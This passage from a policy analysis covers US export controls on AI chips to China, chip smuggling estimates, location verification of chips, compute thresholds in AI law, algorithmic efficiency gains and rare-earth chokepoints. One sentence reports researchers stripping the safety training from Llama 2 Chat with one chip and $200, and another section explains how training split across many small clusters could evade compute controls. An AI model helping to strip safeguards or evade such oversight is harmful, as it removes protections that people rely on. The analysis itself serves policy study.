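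By 2026 the main gap was that a Chinese company could rent American chips in another country without importing any. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said its November 2026 rule would keep companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in some twenty other places, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure.

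National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already in place if a data centre later changes whom it serves. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the user's parent company is headquartered in the United States. The rule also scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that officials had never enforced.

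The legal basis for the US restrictions on remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the service of supplying computing capacity, and had asked Congress for new powers over it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House has passed a bill that would grant those powers. China promised "necessary measures" in response to the restrictions, according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026). It has used its hold on minerals to answer earlier controls.

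### The H20 and H200

The US government has been less consistent about which finished chips China may buy. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the early limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for it, which led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Officials cleared the H20 again a few months later.

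That December President Trump approved sales of the much faster H200 to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the reasoning was that selling an older chip while withholding the newest might slow China's push to make its own. Under a rule of January 2026, exports to China can't exceed half the number of such chips sold to American customers. Each chip has to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff there.

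Beijing then became the larger obstacle. The United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

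Beijing's refusal undermines the argument for selling the H200, since a chip that Beijing keeps out can't make Chinese firms more dependent on Nvidia. It also shows that some of China's current shortage is self-imposed. Trump now suggests that Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, could go to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Congress may act first by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as good as Blackwell for at least 18 months.

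### How much China makes for itself

SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and was running a pilot 5-nanometre line with DUV machines, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion. It has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

These are company plans, and the volumes are still small by world standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia sells. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that Epoch considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main obstacle to expansion. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, so the shortage is probably the clearest effect of a control on Chinese output today.

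Chinese lithography is further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

It is hard to say what chips China would have made without the controls. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, five years before the restrictions on Huawei, so it would have spent heavily on domestic factories anyway. It had less success persuading customers to use the chips they made. TSMC made Huawei's AI processors until 2020, and Huawei would very likely have moved to TSMC's better processes as they became available. Chinese factories would also have bought EUV machines if the Dutch had let them. The controls are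 therefore the main reason Chinese chips are worse, but they have also helped domestic production grow faster.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips, and the estimates use different units:

- Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.
- The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumed for 2026 that smugglers would take 4 per cent of the chips American companies planned to make, or 276,000. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports both this assumption and the figure for 2024.
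- Epoch AI put the total by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one, according to the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026).
- SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models where chips go after production, estimated in 2026 that China had received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides the 1.5 gigawatts by the power each chip draws to get 1.5 million Blackwell chips or 2.1 million H200s. The true number is lower if the 1.5 gigawatts include power for the rest of the server and its cooling.

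Trade records document far less of this trade than the models estimate. C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies such records, traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese research institutions over about half a year, and $13.4 million of shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, and that shell companies handled the largest share of the trade. The documented sums are therefore a minimum, and the models' estimates depend on assumptions about chips whose buyers nobody can identify.

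Court cases show that a single smuggling scheme can be large. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw. The prosecutors allege that about $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and that $510 million worth of them ended up with Alibaba in China. The defendants allegedly set out substitute servers for auditors and moved identification labels onto them. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 Nvidia servers, 74 of which reached China under papers that listed Japan as the destination.

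Another approach is to estimate China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign rentals and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reached almost the same number. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the second estimate depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. It found that the work needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips were in use at any time. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million. Both values are within the article's plausible range.

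IFP's more recent figures are higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a forecast of 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews reports that IFP expected rented foreign capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or from about 22 to 32 per cent of the total. Renting was mostly lawful before November 2026, so it was a workaround rather than leakage, and stricter policing of shipments would not have affected it. IFP published the forecast while arguing for tighter limits on foreign cloud services. The new rule is partly a test of whether the growth can be stopped.

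### Proving where a chip is

Smugglers benefit from the fact that an exporter rarely knows where a chip is a year after selling it. Several proposals would make the chip help to answer. It would send a signed reply to a server at a known place, and the server would time it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

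A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, or another machine in Singapore could answer in its place.

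Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the method gives only an approximate location. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to find a warehouse but precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and lets the department choose among timed signals, site audits and other methods (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early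 December to attach this bill, the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so none of the three was law.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible but never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (specialist cloud companies) outside the United States to install its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date and has not said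 what happens to a customer who refuses. More than 100,000 chips already use the software, which is few compared with the higher smuggling estimates.

The security objection is that such a system could do more than report a chip's location. Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, as Reuters reported before he introduced the bill. Anyone who broke into that kind of system could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a later draft that prohibited features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and left more intrusive measures to a study. The prohibition addresses the most serious concern, but even a system that only reports locations gives attackers a new target.

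Privacy is harder to protect because the system exists to collect records. Fleet Intelligence sends operating data from a customer's servers to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A foreign cloud company may not want its main supplier, or the US government, to know how much capacity it has and where. Beijing already worries that H200s passing through the United States could acquire hidden vulnerabilities, and compulsory tracking is unlikely to ease that concern. Limiting the reports to a chip's identity and approximate location would reduce the problem but provide less information about misuse.

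The alternatives to timed signals are vulnerable to deception. Rehman objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which give an operator time to prepare, and the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled auditors with substitute servers. A signed reply from each chip would make this trick much harder. It would not show who is using the chip, however, so the November rule on rented computing power has to rely on data centres checking their customers.

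### Time bought and leverage overstated

The case that the controls bought time is strongest for manufacturing. Six years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei produces a few per cent of Nvidia's output by computing power, using older manufacturing processes than the leading companies. Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China up to 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese companies also pay smugglers' prices for chips and rent servers in Malaysia, which they would not do if domestic chips were just as good.

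The effect on AI models is smaller than the effect on chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an IFP analysis in which America's roughly sixteen-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead was closer to six and a half. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If that is right, Chinese developers recovered about half of the delay without obtaining more chips.

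Dallas, who thinks market share overstates American leverage, had warned of this kind of response. He expected Chinese firms to redesign products, find other ways to the same goal and move their research in new directions, as well as smuggle and copy. Huawei now links thousands of weaker chips into one system, which partly makes up for their lower quality but uses more electricity. Dallas also points out that officials promised "a small yard with a high fence" and then kept widening the controls. Washington had listed 800 or more Chinese organisations since 1997, over 80 per cent of them after the start of 2018.

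His argument applies better to design software and finished chips than to EUV. Distillation and larger clusters reduce the number of good chips a developer needs, but neither lets SMIC make them cheaply. The 343 immersion scanners are the more serious failure. ASML's market share was high throughout, so the failure came from problems with timing and allied agreement.

Chipmaking scanners already in use still need spare parts and engineers. Restricting this servicing could therefore affect existing factories within months or a few years, which is unusual for a control on machines. An early version of the Match Act would have barred companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China. The version that congressional leaders approved in December lets them continue with American permission.

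## How much AI risk control of computing power can remove

Export controls have reduced the number of AI chips that Chinese companies can get, but a shortage of chips makes AI safer only if dangerous uses need a lot of them. Some do, such as training a model that is better than any existing one. Others need only a few chips and a model that somebody else has already trained.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

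Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power. During training, the algorithms use the data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is the best of the three to control, because published data and algorithms are easy to copy, while whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.

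Compute also has a large effect on how capable an AI model is. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, because developers found that larger training runs reliably produced more capable models. The biggest clusters had tens of thousands of chips and used as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, which made them hard to hide.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

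Other parts of the argument have weakened. Newer "reasoning" models get some of their ability from working longer on each question, which uses compute after training. Sastry and colleagues thought that training across huge numbers of scattered machines was technically infeasible, but AI companies and smaller groups now publish methods for training across separate sites. There are also far more chips, and new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

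### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Both need expensive equipment and produce something with lawful and harmful uses. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to the uranium. Governments could give chips serial numbers and track them from factory to data centre, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Compute even has an advantage as a point of control, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

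The comparison with uranium has practical limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the way they might detect uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has thousands, so possessing a model is weak evidence of its owner's intentions.

The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that people can copy a trained model. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training that the controls were meant to prevent, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed to reach a particular AI capability, and the amount needed has been falling quickly.

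### Four routes to harm

A route map for AI has at least four branches, and they need very different amounts of compute.

| Route | Compute needed | Effect of controlling large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new frontier model | 10,000 or more chips | Can block it |
| Misuse a released or stolen model | A few chips | None once the weights are out |
| Run many copies of an existing model | A few chips per copy, but many in total | None, though a control on large data centres could limit it |
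| Build a small specialised model | About a hundredth of a large model's training compute, or less | Little |

AlphaFold 2, a small specialised model, predicts protein shapes better than people can. Its developers trained it with about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4, a leading general model of 2023. AlphaFold 2 is a tool for ordinary science, but a harmful biological model might need as little compute. Changing an existing model can take even less. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public.

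There is no reliable estimate of how much expected harm comes from each route. Sastry et al. and Barnett explain why large training runs are important but don't estimate their share of the risk, and there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

But the routes are connected, because every released, stolen or copied model first had to be trained. If a control prevents developers from training a dangerous model, nobody can later release or steal it. Large training runs therefore have a risk share close to one for general models that don't exist yet, and zero for models that already exist.

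How much harm a control removes therefore depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose 60 of 100 units of future harm would come from large models that nobody has trained yet. A training control with 90 per cent coverage and 20 per cent displacement would remove about 43 units. If governments waited until developers had trained the models behind half of those 60 units, the same control would remove only about 22. This is why Barnett wants governments to act before a dangerous model exists, even though nobody can say exactly when one will.

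### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a way to identify them. Most have chosen the number of operations used in training, where an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For a language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments processed

Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion word fragments takes about 10²⁶ operations. If H100 chips run at 30 per cent of their top speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, the training would take about 43,000 of them three months.

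*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples of such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law passed later that year also uses 10²⁶. None of these rules bans training above the threshold.

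*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set limits above which training would be illegal. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would also require licensing or monitoring for training above 10²² operations and for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

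The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Tests for dangerous abilities can only be run once a model exists, and they can miss risks that nobody thought to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore defends thresholds as an indirect but practical measure of risk, and suggests using tests to adjust them.

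Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes rapidly. Her criticism applies more strongly to a permanent ban than to a reporting rule, since a mistaken reporting rule only makes a harmless developer do some paperwork.

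### How quickly a threshold decays

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then:

operations needed after t years = operations needed today ÷ gᵗ

The table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today and shows three possible rates of improvement, with the same assumption about chip speed as before.

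| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a three-month run | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,700 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ | 170 | 10 months |

After two years, the run still needs a large data centre at the lowest rate, but a university or a modest company could do it at the highest.

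The 3-fold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to data on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their plausible range of 5 to 14 months means yearly gains of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The study covers only the initial training on text, so it leaves out later steps that can greatly improve a model.

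Other methods have given similar results. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites another estimate of about 3-fold a year and a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The 6-fold row is an intermediate case. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale and found progress that was faster than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

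The 16-fold rate is the median in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measured how fast the compute needed for each level of capability fell, using models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Weighting the levels by how reliable the author judged them gave 60-fold instead. The author expected about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

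MIRI's analysis covers later training steps and more recent models, which makes it more relevant to present policy. But few models set new records for efficiency, so each trend depends on little data, and developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. Anson Ho, who co-wrote both statistical studies, is sceptical of all the figures. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he notes that published estimates and their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and that if one critic is right, the rate in one of his own papers could be up to nine times too high. His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Across that range, reaching the same capability two years later could take anywhere from a quarter to 1/2,500 of the original compute.

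The formula also assumes that progress is steady and does not depend on how much compute developers have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a single change in model design, from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. The benefit grew with the size of the training run. In Ho's summary, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These experiments were tiny compared with frontier training, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

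If the pattern holds at larger scales, a computing threshold might work well for years and then fail suddenly after one discovery. A limit on training runs could also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it, because developers would have fewer chances to use improvements that work best at large scale.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a full parliamentary vote. But if training efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the Commission would have to cut the threshold by 90% every ten months to keep covering the same capability. Each cut would bring more developers under the rules, many of them making harmless models, but increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold if it stayed fixed.

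### After a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Researchers and small companies benefit because they can study and adapt a model they couldn't afford to train. But a control on training can no longer affect the model, since its developer has already used the compute to train it.

According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them could hold such a model, which is below even the 16-chip limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Adapting a model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally.

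The lag between the best closed models and the open models that match them limits how long a control on closed models alone can help. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the American lead over China, which the Institute for Progress put at about six and a half months, gives a rough idea of the lag. The lag may be shorter or longer for a particular danger, such as hacking. An open developer can also match the leader's model with less compute than the leader used. Over six and a half months, the compute needed would fall by almost half if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and by more than three quarters if it improved 16-fold.

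Stealing a model has the same effect as releasing it, except that the owner doesn't choose when it happens. Governments can't undo either by ordering the owner to delete the model. Training normally leaves many copies on different chips, and Barnett writes that nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

### Running models, scattered training and old chips

All the legal thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) depend on training compute, and none imposes duties on a developer based on the compute used to run a model. This leaves a gap for reasoning models, which can become more capable by running longer. A developer could also stay under a threshold by adapting a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

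A control on large data centres could still limit what people do with many copies of a model. The 43,000 H100s in the earlier example could run about 2,700 copies of a terabyte-sized model, at 16 chips each. Anyone who wanted that many copies for a hacking campaign would need to own or rent a large cluster, and a cloud company might notice the rental. One person using a single copy to plan an attack would be much harder to find among millions of lawful users.

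Training a model across many small sites could defeat a control that applies only to large clusters. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges updates with the others, so the sites don't need the very fast connections used inside a data centre. Suppose the largest cluster allowed without monitoring is 16 H100s. A three-month run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 2,700 such clusters, ignoring the efficiency lost by splitting the work. Organising that many secretly would be very difficult, but if training became 16 times more efficient each year, eleven would be enough after two years.

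Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. He accepts that a skilled developer might evade such checks. Lowering the permitted cluster size would catch more of the scattered runs, but inspectors would have many more sites to visit.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track than new ones, which come from a few factories. Epoch AI reports that shipments of one type of chip, Broadcom's TPUs, reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. About 2 per cent of those could carry out the 10²⁶ run in three months.

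Rapid growth reduces the existing stock's share of total computing power. If the total also grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up 40 per cent of it after one year and 16 per cent after two, even if none wore out. But the old chips could still do as much work as before, and better algorithms would make that work more useful. Tracking new chips can therefore help a government limit who leads in AI, but it does less to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability.

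### What a lead is worth

Sastry and colleagues accept that a particular capability becomes easier to reach every year. But they argue that the frontier moves too, so the most capable models will still need the largest clusters as long as extra compute keeps improving them. Efficiency gains help the leaders as well as the followers. If a control limited a developer to a tenth of the leader's compute, the developer would need about 25 months to reach the leader's present level if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or 10 months if it improved 16-fold. By then, the leader would probably have moved further ahead.

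*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support to the idea that compute will stay important. Its model predicts that if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would also grow half as fast. The prediction assumes that compute causes this progress, which is hard to establish because the two have grown together for years.

A lead in AI is most useful in a contest between states, because a government with better AI can often counter a rival's weaker system. A capability that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous however good the leading model is, so controls on computing power delay that harm but do not prevent it. Software companies could use the delay to find and fix flaws with an advanced model before attackers have a similar one.

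In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about relying on such defences because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. They prefer an international halt, which would need the same chip tracking but far more political agreement. A few months' warning probably helps defenders more in computer security than in public health, where new vaccines and hospital capacity take longer to prepare.

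Governments could also use computing power to find out who is developing advanced AI. If cloud companies had to identify customers who rent very large clusters, a government could learn who was planning a frontier model before the model existed. It could then ask about safety tests and security against theft. The rule would still help if its size threshold were somewhat wrong, because the developers most likely to reach a new capability first would usually still be above it. It would do little to reveal someone misusing an old model on a few chips.

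### Privacy and concentrated power

Records of what people compute can reveal trade secrets and private information. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer devices and small clusters from controls. They estimated that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a rule for large clusters would affect very few people. New technology might also let a chip confirm that its owner followed the rules without revealing anything else about the work.

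This protection becomes harder to keep as efficiency improves. A government watching for runs that need 43,000 chips would have to monitor only a few large companies. If 170 chips were enough, it would have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses too. Each additional check would intrude more on privacy, and the government would still be less likely to find every dangerous run. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

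He also argues that a lasting limit on training would require restricting some AI research, possibly with regular interviews of researchers. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and hard to justify unless the danger were both severe and well established.

Controls on compute can also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues warn that large companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors, and that officials could use their control over compute to suppress dissent. Requiring several parties to approve the largest training runs would make it harder for one of them to act recklessly, but it would also let any of them block useful runs.

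Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies instead. Governments would then have fewer sites to track, but universities and small firms would depend more on a few large companies. Some of those companies also develop frontier models, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions on their work.

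## How a chokepoint weakens once it is used

Many chokepoints last until somebody uses them, unlike controls on computing power, which better algorithms erode even if nobody enforces them. When a supplier cuts off its buyers, or threatens to, they start spending money on ways to do without it, and the supplier has less power over them the next time. China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lamps and catalysts, in 2010 and has restricted them again since 2025. The two episodes illustrate how buyers adapt and how long it takes.

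### Stocks, redesign and new suppliers

A cut-off raises the price of the input and makes buyers fear a second cut-off. Buyers can draw on their stocks the same day, and smugglers can start within weeks if the goods are small and valuable. Redesigning a product to use less of the input takes months or years, because the maker has to test the new version. A new mine or chemical plant usually takes longest, and investors will pay for it only if they expect prices to stay high after it opens. Each response reduces what buyers need from the original supplier, so its market share falls and a second cut-off hurts less.

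The quick responses give buyers time for the slow ones. Let s be the fraction of normal use that buyers save and a the fraction they get elsewhere. Then:

months until stocks run out = months of stock ÷ (1 − s − a)

A factory with six months of stock can run for six months if it changes nothing. If it halves its use and gets a quarter of the normal amount elsewhere, it can run for two years. This assumes the savings begin at once and the owner is willing to run the stock down.

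Buyers adapt quickly when other firms already make the input and have spare capacity, or when they can accept a slightly worse version. They adapt slowly when a replacement needs a new plant or long testing. The original supplier can also slow adaptation by resuming cheap sales after a short interruption, bankrupting newcomers before they recover their costs.

### Japan after the 2010 cut-off

Most rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they occur together and are hard to separate. China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped.

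China denied that it had imposed an embargo on rare earth exports to Japan, and the political scientist Iain Johnston found no obvious pattern in Japanese customs data to confirm one. In *Market structure and economic sanctions* (2021), Gholz and Hughes reply that they think China did try to interrupt supplies, and that the normal trade is so small that one small ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could meet much of Japan's demand.

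The prices of individual rare-earth elements rose between 10-fold and 45-fold, peaking in 2011, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. Some companies held on to their stocks because they feared worse shortages. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had a year's supply of recyclable magnet waste, but its customers wanted it to leave that untouched and build up a second year's supply.

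Redesigning products helped more. Hitachi Metals, for example, developed motor magnets that used less dysprosium, one of the heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than the light ones. A Japanese industry association later reported that demand for some elements did not recover even after supplies returned to normal. Gholz and Hughes conclude that Japan adapted well enough to avoid most of the harm. They argue that the harm a sanction does depends on how much of the supply the sender controls, how much of the demand comes from the target, and how easily the target's buyers can adjust.

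Their account of the economics is persuasive, but Japan released the captain less than three weeks after the collision, too soon for any factory to have redesigned its magnets. China therefore got its immediate demand while Japanese officials still feared the shortage, but the status of the islands did not change.

Japan's government then set aside 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion) for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes, according to *Chained to China*, a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from more than 90 per cent in 2010 to about 60 per cent, and Caixin Global (2026) puts it at 58 per cent in 2024. With the elasticity that the leverage formula uses for goods, that decline means losing Chinese supply would raise prices by 20 per cent instead of 58 per cent.

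According to TrendForce, Japan's economy ministry said in January that the country still got all its heavy rare earths from China, a serious gap that the average does not show. New mines had mostly added light rare earths. The Australian company Lynas, which has had Japanese backing, opened a plant in Malaysia in 2013 and now reserves 75 per cent of its heavy rare-earth oxide for Japan. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt.

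China eased its restrictions after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and abolished its export quotas in 2015. Alfaro and colleagues think this easing lowered prices more than new foreign producers did. Smuggling had undermined the quotas, so the Chinese government also cut the number of producers from more than 100 to six by 2016, which made exports easier to police. In 2020 it passed a law that combined various export controls into one system. Buyers had become less dependent on China, but China had also become better at withholding the goods.

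### Patents and exports after a shortage

Alfaro and colleagues tested whether the 2010 restrictions made foreign industries more inventive. They first estimated how much of each rare earth every manufacturing industry needs, directly and through its suppliers. They multiplied each amount by an expert score for how hard the element is to replace:

an industry's exposure = sum over elements of (amount needed × difficulty of replacement)

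They then used patent and export data from 2002 to 2018 to compare more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. They used an AI model to match about 30,000 rare-earth patents to industries and pick out the patents for using the metals more efficiently or replacing them. One of these, from the South Korean firm Daesung Electric, described a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and cited the recent price rise as a reason.

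Outside China, an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average had 7.4 per cent more such patents after the shock than it otherwise would have had. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which would add up to about 3 per cent over eight years. In China, where the metals stayed available, exposure had no clear effect on patents or exports.

The two groups of industries had followed similar trends before 2010, which supports the comparison. Alfaro and colleagues also accounted for subsidies, demand and each industry's total patents, because some of these industries were growing as countries adopted electric cars and wind turbines. The effect on exports varied by country, and was large in Japan but too small to distinguish from zero in the United States. Because the study compares industries with one another, it can't show that the shortage raised a country's total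 exports.

Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade to estimate the overall cost of Chinese restrictions. In the model, the restrictions cause considerable losses abroad if technology stays fixed, but firms avoid almost all of the loss if they can redirect their research. The model omits how long that research takes, so this result is of little use to a factory whose magnets run out next month.

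### Three chip materials

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, which is used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film for displays. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea regarded the measure as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

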